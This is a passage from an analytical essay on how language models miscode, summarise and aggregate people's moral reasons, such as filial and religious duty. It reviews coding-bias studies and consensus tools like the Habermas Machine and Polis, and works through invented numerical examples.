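*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) and other work on moral foundations found the opposite error. The 2025 paper reports that models did worst on loyalty and sanctity, missing 58 to 90% of the texts in those categories, though they were reasonably good at detecting that a text had some moral content. Smaller models that researchers had trained specifically on labelled examples did better.

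These omissions can look much like recasting in a final count. Suppose 100 answers express loyalty and another 100 express care. A model that misses 70 of the first group and 20 of the second will report 30 answers about loyalty and 80 about care. The population will seem far more concerned with care than with loyalty, even though the model did not recode any loyalty answers as care.

*MFTCXplain* (2025) found a similar gap between detecting moral content and categorising it, using tweets in English, Italian, Portuguese and Persian. F1 for recognising hate speech was often above 0.7, but F1 for choosing the moral category rarely exceeded 0.35. GPT-4o's best category score was 0.44, in Italian. Scores in Persian and Portuguese were consistently lower. A team that tested its model only on whether a comment is morally charged would therefore overestimate how well it codes moral content, especially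 if it tested in English or Italian.

### Religious hopes in Bangladesh

The clearest measured tilt away from religious codes comes from interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) compares trained sociologists' coding of the transcripts, which were machine-translated into English, with coding by ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and two versions of Llama 2. The sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews.

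The experts coded secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while ChatGPT coded them about 3 times as often. Religious aspirations therefore made up about 45% of the combined total in the experts' coding and 25% in ChatGPT's. Someone who saw only ChatGPT's results would think these parents were much less concerned with religion than they were.

ChatGPT applied the codes for secular and religious hopes too often, especially the secular one. If the experts had found 120 secular and 100 religious passages, for example, ChatGPT might have found 450 and 150. The model judged each code separately, so a passage about a son who will study the Quran could have received both labels. The published comparison shows that misclassification distorted the balance between the codes, but not that ChatGPT turned religious hopes into secular ones. To establish that, the researchers would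 have to count the passages that lost the religious label and gained the secular one.

The codebook may have contributed to the imbalance. ChatGPT's instructions limited the religious label to explicit wishes, such as wanting the child to become an Islamic scholar or pray regularly, and excluded anything the child already did. The codebook's examples of value-oriented aspirations, which include living with dignity and being a good human being, are vaguer and easier to find in an answer. A devout parent may also think that being a good person means obeying God, and a human expert could recast that hope as secular as easily as a model could.

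Ashwin and colleagues also found that the errors depended on who was speaking. In the experts' coding, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children significantly more often than their hosts did. ChatGPT's coding showed a small, statistically insignificant difference in the opposite direction. Interviewing more people would not remove such an error, because it does not average out. The models are now very old, but the paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in August 2026, and its test for errors that differ between groups applies to any model.

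### Security in Chinese interviews

*Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on twelve two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes and anxieties and the social issues facing their families. Translators put the interviews into English, and the models then had to name the three most important of Schwartz's ten values for each person. The results did not fit the pattern we would expect if models simply imposed Western individualism on what they read, which is too much independence, pleasure and personal success.

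Six experts did the same task, and their majority choice served as the correct answer. They often disagreed, and their Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for more than two coders, was 0.389. To estimate how well a model could be expected to do, the researchers compared each expert with the majority of the others. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and the ranking score gives more weight to values near the top.

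| Coder | F1 for the three values | Score for their ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 | 56.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Small | 50.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, small version | 24.9 | 17.9 |

Because each expert and model names three values, F1 is the share of the three that match. Both Qwen3 and the typical expert matched about 1.7. Choosing three of the ten values at random would match 0.9 on average, for a score of 30, so the small DeepSeek model did worse than chance. The small difference between Qwen3 and the experts means little, because there were only twelve interviews and results varied widely between them. Qwen3 was clearly further behind the experts on the ranking.

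All four models chose security much more often than the experts did. Schwartz groups security with conformity and tradition, opposite self-direction in his circle of values. So the models' most consistent error is evidence against the idea that coding errors always favour individualism.

But coding a response as security can also obscure a communal reason. Schwartz defines security as the safety, harmony and stability of society, of relationships and of oneself. Suppose a woman saves for her parents' old age because she owes it to them. "Security" describes what the money will provide but omits her duty, much as "supports elder wellbeing" did for the son. Unlike the Bangladeshi coding, this task allowed only three values, so a model that wrongly chose security had to leave out another value. If it left out tradition or benevolence, it may have recast a duty as protection from harm, but if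 it left out achievement or hedonism, it moved away from individualism.

Kostina and colleagues did not trace which value security replaced in each interview, so their result shows only that the models' coding differed from the experts'. They suggest that the models might also have noticed something the experts overlooked, which is possible given the questions about people's anxieties and the disagreements among the experts. Kostina and colleagues do not report whether any of the six experts came from China, and a Chinese reader might have found both the experts and the models wrong about what a family owes its members.

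### The same verdict for different reasons

Studies that compare people's reasons with models' reasons come closest to measuring recasting. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, asked people and models to judge 500 short English scenarios and give reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict 88 to 89% of the time, with kappas of about 0.85, but their reasons were less similar to people's than their verdicts were.

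The difference was largest when someone gave an excuse for not doing what they were supposed to do. In one scenario, a driver claims not to need to pay cash at a toll booth because the car is stolen. All three human annotators and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. Across these scenarios, the annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

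Annotators who saw a moral issue in an excuse could also name the principles involved. They chose promise-keeping most often, in 27% of their choices, while the models chose it much less and chose harm, respect and justice more. This resembles recasting. A promise creates an obligation to the person who received it, whereas we owe it to everyone to respect them and not harm them. A model that replaces the broken promise with harm reaches the same verdict but changes who was owed something and why.

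The models did not always shift towards harm, however. In everyday scenarios about right and wrong, harm made up 41% of people's reasons but only 35% of the leading models', and the models named respect more often than people did. Freedom, the listed principle closest to personal autonomy, is not among the shifts that Machidon and colleagues describe.

People's reasons also differed a good deal from one another's. The researchers measured overlap as the number of principles that both coders chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. For excuses, the average overlap was 0.265 between two people and 0.235 between a person and a model, so people differed from each other almost as much as they differed from the models. The systematic shift away from promises is therefore stronger evidence of a difference between people and models than the low overlap is.

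The models in this study gave their own reasons rather than coding someone else's, and a model that seldom cites promises in its own reasoning may still identify one in a text. The five annotators were of broadly Central European background, so the study compares models with people from only one part of the West. It shows that models can reach the same verdict for different reasons, but it does not show how they interpret a duty from another tradition.

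*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) compares how a person and a model code other people's words. A researcher with expertise in disability and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each analysed interviews with 31 disabled university students about support from robots and voice assistants. Another researcher then rated the codes in the three most similar and three least similar pairs, and judged that three of the model's six codes carried a high risk of misrepresenting the speaker.

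In one case, a student worried that robots might be biased and named sexism, racism and ableism. The model's code mentioned "bias and discrimination". The loss of "ableism" matters in a study of disabled people, but the code keeps the worry and its basis, so by the test used here it is omission through abstraction. In another case, the model's code referred to "anxious users", which the rater saw as erasing a first-person experience. But the student had also spoken of "someone who has anxiety", so the general wording came partly from the student.

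The third case is more serious. A student said that the robot listened like a sounding board and that it would be great if it could help with something, perhaps an essay. The human coded this as "sense of being listened to", while the model coded it as the robot being useful for practical tasks such as emailing. The model changed what the student valued from a relationship to a service. This looks like recasting, although the student did ask for practical help, which the human code omits. These three codes came from one model and were all judged by one rater, so they illustrate such errors but can't show how common they are.

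The same study used a *confusion matrix*, a table showing how often items from one category were placed in each of the others. Remarks that the human analyst had grouped under "power dynamics", a theme about being in control, were spread fairly evenly over three of the model's five themes. None of the model's theme names mentions power. A reader of the model's analysis would find most of the remarks but might never learn that students were concerned about control.

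### Measuring a shift from duty to rights

No published study appears to measure how often models move answers from duty or community codes to rights or autonomy codes. Cheng and Hale's result for filial piety comes closest, but their list had no heading for family duty, rights or autonomy. A confusion matrix for testimony could measure the shift directly.

The answers would have to include the speakers' reasons and stay in the original language. *Community readers*, people fluent in both the language and the moral tradition of an answer, would code the answers without seeing the model's output. At least two should code each answer and report their agreement as kappa. Their codebook would need codes for family, communal and religious duty, for rights, harm and autonomy, and for anything that fits none of these.

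Suppose the readers find 100 answers based on duty or community and 100 based on rights, harm or autonomy. Two models code them as follows.

| Model and readers' code | Duty or community | Rights, harm or autonomy | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 100 duty answers | 70 | 22 | 8 |
| Model A, 100 rights answers | 6 | 90 | 4 |
| Model B, 100 duty answers | 80 | 14 | 6 |
| Model B, 100 rights answers | 14 | 80 | 6 |

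Both models code 160 of the 200 answers correctly, an accuracy of 80%. But model A miscodes 22% of the duty answers as rights, harm or autonomy, and only 6% of the other answers as duty. Model B makes equal numbers of errors in the two directions. Error rates need to be calculated separately for each group of answers, because in a sample made up mostly of duty answers even an unbiased model would move more answers away from duty than towards it. With 100 answers in each group, a gap of 16 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but a gap of five could easily be.

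If answers can have several labels, the researchers should count a shift only when the model omits the duty label and adds a rights, harm or autonomy label that the readers did not choose. Otherwise they would confuse recasting with the over-labelling that Ashwin and colleagues found. They would also need to read the shifted answers, since a model might have misinterpreted a clumsy sentence.

Two comparisons would help to find the cause. The team could run the same model with a codebook that has no headings for duty. Any additional answers the model then codes as rights, harm or autonomy are due to the codebook. The team could also ask people who know the language but not the tradition to code the same answers. If they make the same shift as the model, replacing the model with ordinary human coders won't solve the problem.

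The researchers could add short statements that differ only in the reason:

- "I care for my mother because I am her son."
- "I care for my mother because she is in pain."
- "I care for my mother because I enjoy her company."

A model that codes all three statements as care is coding the action and ignoring the reason for it. Such statements would be easy to write in any language, but models would probably code them more accurately than real answers, which are less tidy.

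*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar, 2025) presents a collection of moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, with labels for ethical principles and information about the annotators' moral and cultural backgrounds. The labels concern how annotators judged a dilemma, so a study of recasting would still need people's own accounts of what they owe and why.

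## Summarising testimony and drafting group statements

Unlike a coder, a model that summarises in its own words doesn't choose from a fixed list, so nobody can check the headings beforehand and notice that family duty is missing. Any recasting happens in the choice of a verb or of the reason given after "because", and the result reads like plain reporting. A summary also has no residual code to show that part of an answer didn't fit, and researchers can't calculate an F1 score because there is no single correct summary to compare it with.

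This freedom also has an advantage, because a summary can include a person's reasons. "He cares for his mother because he is her son" is a good summary, and it doesn't need a matching category in a codebook.

### One testimony in three stages

Suppose a town council asks residents how it should help old people, and the son gives a longer answer:

> "My brother found a good care home for our mother, and the nurses there are kind. But I care for her because I am her son; it is not mine to choose. Since I lost my job I can't always pay for her medicine. The council could help me with that."

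A model summarises each answer, groups the summaries into themes and drafts a group statement from the themes. Each of the invented texts below might satisfy a reader who compared it only with the previous one.

| Stage | Text | Who owes the mother care, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | "I care for her because I am her son" | Her son, because he is her son |
| Individual summary | "He looks after his mother out of a strong sense of responsibility, prefers this to a care home, and would welcome financial help." | Her son feels that he does |
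| Theme | "Support for family caregivers" | Left open |
| Group statement | "Older people should be able to choose the care that suits them, and families who provide it deserve support." | Nobody in particular; old people are entitled to a choice |

The individual summary leaves out why the son has a duty to provide care. It attributes the care to "a strong sense of responsibility", which a kind neighbour could also feel. The word "prefers" is worse, because he denied that the matter was up to him.

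The theme is accurate, but it no longer mentions a duty. Themes are usually noun phrases, which can leave out how their parts are related. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes how turning "how quickly cracks grow in glass" into "glass crack growth rate" removes the linking words, so a newcomer has to know already how the parts fit together. "Family caregivers" likewise doesn't show who owes care to whom. Whoever drafts the group statement from this theme needs a reason that residents can agree with, and gives the old person's choice as that reason.

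The summary in the table could have been faithful to his testimony without being longer. "He says that he owes his mother care because he is her son, and asks for money so that he can provide it" also has 23 words.

### The morals of 14 novels

No study described here tests which of those two summaries a model would tend to write. The nearest evidence concerns fiction. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries including Egypt, Japan, Korea and Brazil, and machine-translated each into all 14 countries' languages. Three people read each of the 196 resulting texts and each wrote its moral in one sentence, which gave 588 morals. Seven models did the same, instructed to answer as a native speaker who grew up in the relevant country. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, though both are now old.

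The first measure was similarity in meaning, which software calculates by turning each sentence into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Morals that people from different countries wrote for the same story had an average similarity of about 0.42, out of a maximum of 1. Gemini's morals for different countries scored 0.57 and GPT-4o's scored 0.68. For a Dutch detective novel, nearly all of GPT-4o's 14 morals and half of Gemini's mention justice. Only one of 14 randomly chosen human morals mentions it, and another of those 14 is "Even an old hand can make a mistake."

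The difference between people and models is large, but three features of the study make it less surprising:

- People from the same country were only about 0.01 more alike than people from different countries, so most of the variety that the models lacked was between individual readers, not between cultures.
- Each human moral had a different author, whereas one model wrote all 14 of its morals for a story. A single person asked to do that would repeat things too.
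- The prompt told the models to reflect values "important and widely accepted in your culture", while the survey asked people only for the story's central lesson.

The second point also applies to a consultation in which one model writes every summary of what thousands of people have said, each in their own way.

Two readers of the Korean novel, one writing in German and one in Dutch, wrote morals about fate, while the GPT-4o morals printed beside theirs are about love and sacrifice. ChatGPT also left out fate in the earlier result from the Japanese hospital interviews. Two examples are too few to show a pattern, but fate would be worth including in a test.

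Wu and Piper then had models label every moral with Schwartz's ten values. The table shows the share of morals that GPT-4o labelled with each of six values.

| Value | People's morals | GPT-4o's morals | Gemini's morals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 16% | 43% | 33% |
| Security | 17% | 45% | 24% |
| Benevolence | 13% | 33% | 27% |
| Universalism | 14% | 29% | 17% |
| Conformity | 7% | 9% | 8% |
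| Tradition | 1% | 1% | 3% |

The models tilt towards autonomy, but much less than the table suggests. Self-direction makes up 20% of all the labels for people, 25% for GPT-4o and 27% for Gemini. In the table, the models seem to at least double the emphasis on independence, but they also mentioned more values in general. About 36% of people's morals expressed none of the ten values, compared with 3% of the models'.

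The models' morals cluster around a few values more than people's do. The first four values in the table account for 73% of the labels on people's morals, 86% on GPT-4o's and 83% on Gemini's. Because these four include security and benevolence, the models' morals shift towards familiar values more than towards individualism. The labels are also unreliable. When Gemini did the labelling, it applied self-direction to 42% of people's morals instead of 16%, although the share was still higher for the models' morals.

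In a separate survey, people in the same 14 countries compared pairs of morals and generally preferred those written by GPT-4o to those written by people, even people from their own country. So readers may prefer a model's wording even when it covers a narrower range of ideas. The study has no cases from China, South Asia or Sub-Saharan Africa. The son's reason should also be easier for a model to keep than the moral of a novel, because he has already stated it, while a reader can draw any lesson from a novel.

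### Unusual reasons in large summaries

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined summaries of real people's opinions. The researchers recruited 3,000 people in the United States, 300 for each of ten questions on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and public health insurance. Five models wrote 750 summaries of the answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative it was, how balanced it was, and whether policymakers should use it. The summary did not include their opinions, so they were judging whether an account of other people's views also covered their own.

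The researchers trained a small model on these judgements and used it to score summaries by 18 language models. To study minority opinions, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions. They identified minority opinions in two ways, by asking people whether their view differed from most Americans' and by using software to pick out opinions with unusual content. The table shows how much lower the minority opinions scored on representation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

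| Minority | Tariffs | How AI has changed my life |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought their view was unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Opinions that software found unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Across all ten questions, the second kind of minority scored 0.036 lower on average, compared with a difference of 0.001 for opinions picked at random. Minority views scored consistently but not dramatically lower. The raters used a five-point scale, on which one point corresponds to 0.125, so the gaps in the table are between a sixth and two-thirds of a point.

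The son's case is closer to what the software counts as a minority. On tariffs, the software searched separately among people who expected good effects, people who expected bad ones and people who were unsure, so it could find those who held a common position for a rare reason. One respondent liked tariffs because they restart conversations about race. The son would resemble this respondent in a town where most residents argue from old people's welfare, since he wants the same help for a different reason. In a town where most residents think as he does, his reason would be the usual one and a summary would be more likely to include it.

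These scores need some caution because the trained judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's, although the best general-purpose model reached just 0.20. The judge may also have marked unusual opinions down because it had seen few like them. Any summary has to leave something out, and rare reasons are obvious candidates. The study gives evidence that the summaries omitted rare reasons, but it didn't check whether they had replaced those reasons with common ones.

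### The Habermas Machine

A group statement has to do more than report, because its purpose is to win people's agreement. The best-known system for drafting one is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It is already a piece of history, since it used a version of Chinchilla, a model older than ChatGPT. It works in four steps:

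1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, for example about immigration or universal childcare.
2. One model drafts several candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how far each member would endorse each candidate, and the system puts forward those likely to do best.
4. The members write critiques, and the models draft and select again.

The study's 5,734 participants, from the United Kingdom, preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, puts the preference at just over 56%. Groups were also less divided after using the machine, unlike groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

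Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that language models in such systems both write the statements and infer the approvals used to choose among them. The people whose approval a draft needs may therefore never see it if its predicted score is low.

This selection can remove a reason even if the model that writes the drafts has no bias towards individualism. A draft that says "Children owe their parents care" will lose the support of members who want the same policy but reject that reason, while "Older people deserve good care" offends nobody. A draft about old people's right to choose could lose the son's support, so the selection tends to leave out contested reasons of every kind. It favours liberal reasons only where most of the group already takes them for granted.

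### Acceptable wording and shared reasons

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) objects that a high ranking shows only that people find a statement acceptable. They may have worked through their differences, or the model may have found wording that everyone could accept. Flechtner calls the Habermas Machine result "underdetermined" rather than wrong, and proposes using a measure from political science, the Deliberative Reason Index, to tell the two apart.

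Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of participants, the index takes the difference between how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are. It equals one minus twice the average of these differences. If two participants rank the policies almost alike (a correlation of 0.9) but rate the considerations quite differently (0.2), the difference is 0.7 and the index for that pair is −0.4. If they agree or disagree equally on both, it is 1.

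The index would show that a group backs one policy for unrelated reasons, but only if those reasons are on its list of considerations. The list typically has 20 to 40 items taken from public debate, so it can leave out a concept, just as a codebook can. If no item is about what children owe their parents, the son will agree that old people need good care, and his answers will look much like everyone else's.

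Flechtner's own experiments are inconclusive about the Habermas Machine. They consisted mainly of 1,980 runs with groups of five model agents and no people. The agents held a discussion in 1,320 of the runs. In the other 660, they only answered the survey twice, for comparison. The agents started with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies, which is a strong reason not to replace citizens with models, but weaker evidence about a machine that works with real citizens' opinions.

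The Habermas Machine wrote minority critiques into its revised statements, which defenders can cite in its favour. Sharoff accepts that this gave dissenters a mention, but adds that opinions still tended to move towards the majority's position. The round of critiques does give the son a chance to restore his reason. He could write "This is not about choice, I owe it to her", and the next draft might include "Some of us regard this care as a duty that children owe their parents." But he would have to notice that the statement had left out his reason, and think this worth objecting to when the statement already offers the help he asked for.

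People can also agree on a policy without sharing reasons, and a council that only wants to know whether to subsidise medicine may not need more than that. But the group statement becomes misleading if someone later cites it as evidence of what residents believe about parents and children. Zaghouani suggests that every draft include a line naming the remaining conflicts of value. Here it might read, "We disagree about whether this care is a duty of children or a choice for the old person." Nobody has yet tested this proposal, though the extra line would be easy to add.

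### When restating helps the speaker

Some restating may be necessary for people to influence a decision at all. Sharoff argues that official forums favour formal reasoning over stories, so people with relevant experience can go unheard if they don't speak in the expected way. A language model could turn a personal story into a structured argument that officials recognise. The chapter also supports doing this before any summary, because models that learned to summarise from news and reports may misread or overlook informal comments.

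The argument is plausible, but Sharoff offers no test of it. The closest experiments in the chapter go in the opposite direction, making official language easier for the public. In one, between 92 and 96% of sentences in documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying. This shows how wide the gap is between official and everyday language, but it doesn't show whether a model can put a person's story into official language without changing its meaning.

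The son's testimony could become either of these arguments:

- "Care at home costs less than a care home and is better for old people. The council should therefore help carers to pay for medicine."
- "Some residents owe their parents care and cannot hand that duty to a care home. Poverty can prevent them from fulfilling it. The council should therefore help them to pay for medicine."

Both versions have a clear structure and end with his request. The second keeps his reason, which shows that a story can be made formal without being recast. The first gives two reasons he never offered, though it would probably be more likely to persuade a budget committee. If he saw both and chose the first, he would be doing what people do when they let a lawyer argue their case, and it would be patronising to stop him. It becomes a problem if a model chooses it for him, or if the council then records lower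 costs as his reason for looking after his mother.

Jürgen Habermas, after whom the machine is named, proposed a similar division for religion. In "Religion in the Public Sphere" (2006), he argued that believers may use religious reasons in public debate, but that parliaments and courts need reasons accessible to everyone. He treated translating religious reasons into accessible ones as a task that believers and non-believers share. Suppose the woman who fasts because God commands it asks the council, her employer, for earlier shifts during the fast. An official could fairly grant the request on grounds of religious freedom, but it would be wrong to give that as her reason for fasting.

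## How recasting changes the consensus that is counted

A council that invites comments from thousands of residents will mostly read the percentages. *Apparent consensus* is the level of agreement those percentages show after the comments are coded, merged and summarised, and it may differ from what the residents would accept. In the three examples below, the difference comes in turn from merging several reasons under one code, coding one reason as another, and ranking statements by how widely people support them. The examples and their numbers are invented, and the arithmetic is easy to check by hand.

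### Merging reasons under one code

Suppose 100 residents explain why old people should have good care. Forty cite filial duty, 25 religious duty, and 35 the parent's own wellbeing and choice. The codebook has one heading that fits them all, "dignity of older people", so the report shows 100% agreement. The council then asks the same residents whether a child may hand a parent's care to a paid home.

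| Reason | People | Say yes | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filial duty | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Religious duty | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| Parent's wellbeing and choice | 35 | 30 | 86% |
| All, as "dignity of older people" | 100 | 45 | 45% |

All the residents may well care about old people's dignity, and in that sense the 100% figure is true. But a council that took it as support for paid care homes would go against 55 of the 100 people it consulted.

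Merging codes can raise the reported agreement but cannot lower it. Everyone who fits one of the original codes also fits the merged one, so the merged code covers at least as many people as the largest original code, which here has 40 people. At most, it covers the sum of the original codes, which happens when each person gives only one reason. From these answers, a team could report 40% agreement, 65% if it merged the two duties, or 100%, without miscoding any answer.

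Some mergers do little damage. If the team merged filial and religious duty into "duty to care for parents", the new code would cover those 65 people, of whom 15, or 23%, would accept a paid home. That is close to the figure for each duty separately, so the council would lose almost nothing by seeing only the merged code. The same merger might mislead the council on another question, such as whether a mother can release her son from his duty by asking to go into a home. Whether a merger is acceptable depends on the decision the figures will inform.

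Splitting codes can also mislead. If all 100 residents want the council to help pay for medicine but no more than 40% give the same reason, a table of reasons hides their agreement.

A model can also merge codes without anyone deciding that it should. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, let a model build its own codebook as it read survey answers. The codes were coherent at first, but became too broad or redundant as the model read more, and it rarely corrected them. In a long consultation, such a model might report more agreement because its codes had become broader.

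### Coding one reason as another

In the second invented example, residents make 200 statements, 100 based on duty and 100 on autonomy. A model codes 40 of the duty statements as autonomy and five of the autonomy statements as duty. It therefore counts 135 autonomy statements (95 correctly and 40 incorrectly), or 67.5% of the total, which turns an even split into a majority of about two to one.

The general formula needs three quantities. Let *t* be the true share of autonomy statements, *a* the share of duty statements that the model codes as autonomy, and *b* the share of autonomy statements that it codes as duty. The reported share of autonomy, *r*, is then:

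r = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a

If the team knows both error rates, it can solve for the true share:

t = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

Here that gives (0.675 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.50. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

With these error rates, the model would label 40% of statements as being about autonomy even in a community where nobody mentioned it. Autonomy would appear to have a majority whenever its true share exceeded about 18%. The model would overstate autonomy whenever its true share was below about 89%, the point at which the errors in the two directions cancel out. Collecting more statements would not remove this error.

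The correction restores the total but can't identify which of the 135 statements the model got wrong. It also magnifies any mistake in the error rates. If the team estimated *a* from a sample of 100 duty statements that fluent readers had also coded, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 30 to 50%, which would put the corrected share of autonomy anywhere from 58% down to 39%. That range reflects the uncertainty better than the single figure of 67.5%, but it doesn't show which side has the majority. If the two error rates add up to 100%, the formula divides by zero, because the model's labels then carry no information about the statements.

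Comparisons between languages are even less reliable. If speakers of two languages are equally divided between duty and autonomy, but the model recasts duty as autonomy more often in the second language, the count will wrongly show more support for autonomy among speakers of that language.

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| True share of autonomy | 50% | 50% |
| Duty coded as autonomy | 10% | 40% |
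| Autonomy coded as duty | 5% | 5% |
| Reported share of autonomy | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| Corrected with each language's own rates | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected with the average rates | 39% | 61% |

The model's output shows a gap of 15 percentage points between two groups that don't differ. If the team corrects both figures with the average error rates, the overall share comes out right, but the false gap grows to 21 points. For comparing languages, a correction that applies the same error rates to all of them can therefore be worse than none.

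Real differences can disappear in the same way. If the true share of autonomy were 68% in the first language and 50% in the second, the model would report about 67.5% for both. An analyst might then announce a consensus across cultures that existed only in the coding. In much this way, ChatGPT's coding missed a difference that experts had found between Rohingya refugees and their hosts.

### Ranking statements by support across groups

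People can also vote on statements directly, as they do on Remesh and on Polis, an open-source platform whose best-known user is Taiwan's government. Polis participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). They can't reply to one another.

Polis groups participants by how they vote. It records an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map, with those who vote alike close together, and uses a clustering algorithm to divide the map into two to five groups.

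The platform ranks statements by a measure that the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* sets out. For each group, Polis estimates how likely a member is to agree with a statement:

(agree + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in a group has voted, and keep it from reaching 0 or 1 after a few votes. Small and colleagues give the same formula.

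In the third invented example, 196 residents form two groups of 98 and everyone votes on two statements. The table also shows the lower of the two groups' approval rates, which Remesh uses instead of the product.

| Statement | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Both groups together | Minimum | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Older people deserve good care" | 89 | 89 | 91% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
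| "Children must look after their own parents" | 89 | 29 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Polis multiplies 0.90 by 0.90 for the vague statement, which gives 0.81, and 0.90 by 0.30 for the specific duty, which gives 0.27. The duty would fall far down the list, although 60% of residents support it. Even if all 98 members of the first group agreed with it, it would score 0.30, slightly less than the 0.31 for a statement that 55 people in each group accepted.

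The measure is meant to work this way. The Computational Democracy Project says that even a small group united in opposition can keep a statement from scoring well, which prevents a majority from passing off its own view as common ground. As with the Habermas Machine, the formula doesn't single out statements about duties. "Old people alone should decide who looks after them" would also score 0.27 if one group rejected it as firmly.

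Polis also keeps a separate list of the statements that distinguish each group, which it finds by dividing the group's estimated agreement by that of everyone else. For the duty this gives 0.90 / 0.30, so members of the first group are three times as likely as others to agree with it, and Polis would probably list it as characteristic of them. A council would miss the duty only if it read just the consensus list, or had a model summarise just that list.

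#### Who counts as a group

The ranking depends on how the software draws the groups. A statement with an estimated 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five, so scores from different consultations aren't comparable. If residents' votes split mainly over taxes, people who believe in filial duty may be spread across all the groups, and a statement could still score well even if nearly all of those people reject it.

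Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, criticise both platforms for relying on a single division of participants. To score a statement, they would divide participants by whether they approve of another statement and measure support for the first in both groups. They would repeat this for every other statement and average the results. This would help believers in filial duty only if some of the other statements were about filial duty.

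Blair and colleagues also show that the product and the minimum can favour different statements. Suppose there is a group of 70 people and a group of 30, and 60 people in total support a statement. The minimum is highest when 60% of each group agrees. The product is highest when 30 of the 70 and all 30 of the smaller group agree, which scores 0.43, compared with 0.36 when 60% of each group agrees (leaving out the added 1 and 2). A duty that a minority community holds unanimously can therefore score fairly well on Polis if a good part of the majority also accepts it.

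*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* used the minimum and acknowledges that this captures only a narrow notion of consensus. It proposes a formula that can be adjusted from the minimum to overall agreement. The duty would score 60% under overall agreement, still behind the vague statement but no longer near the bottom.

#### Do vague statements win?

The example assumes that the vague statement is more popular. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* supports this assumption, reporting from experience with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that agreement across groups is typically easier to find on bland or abstract statements than on specific ones. It suggests combining the score with a measure of how concrete a statement is.

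*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that, in four sets of Polis data, more ambiguous statements did no better with the less favourable of two groups, and sometimes did worse. The paper suggests that an ambiguous proposal may reassure neither side about what would happen in practice. In other data on collective statements, highly ambiguous wording failed to win over opponents and made supporters less enthusiastic.

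A 2018 Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, offers similar evidence. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) lists the ten statements with the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement. Nearly all are specific, such as those calling for better traffic flow on Scottsville Road (612 for, 29 against) and for officials connected to a project not to vote on it (509 for, 23 against). The list ranks statements by overall votes, so it isn't quite a test of the group measure.

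A statement can be specific without being divisive, which helps reconcile these findings. Faster internet is a specific request that hardly anyone in Bowling Green objected to on moral grounds. A duty of children to parents is also specific, but in the invented town it is divisive. Specific statements do well when the groups want the same thing, and peacebuilders working across a conflict will find fewer statements like that.

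Statements can also become vague before anyone votes on them. For *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), researchers had an early version of Claude summarise the Bowling Green comments and then write new statements likely to win consensus. Claude wrote the statements from its own summary, which listed topics such as traffic but not what people had agreed about them. One statement was that "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community." The researchers could not put the statements to residents, so nobody knows how residents would have voted on them.

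Connor also compared who is responsible for acting in each set of statements. The popular statements are mostly demands on the local government and its utility company, while Claude's are often about what "we should" do. This is a recasting by the test of who owes what to whom, although the consultation had nothing to do with non-Western traditions. The comparison is slightly unfair to Claude, which was told to write something new rather than report existing demands. But if a council adopted Claude's statements as the residents' consensus, most of the demands on the council would be missing.

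### Half of 1,500 people ask for truthfulness

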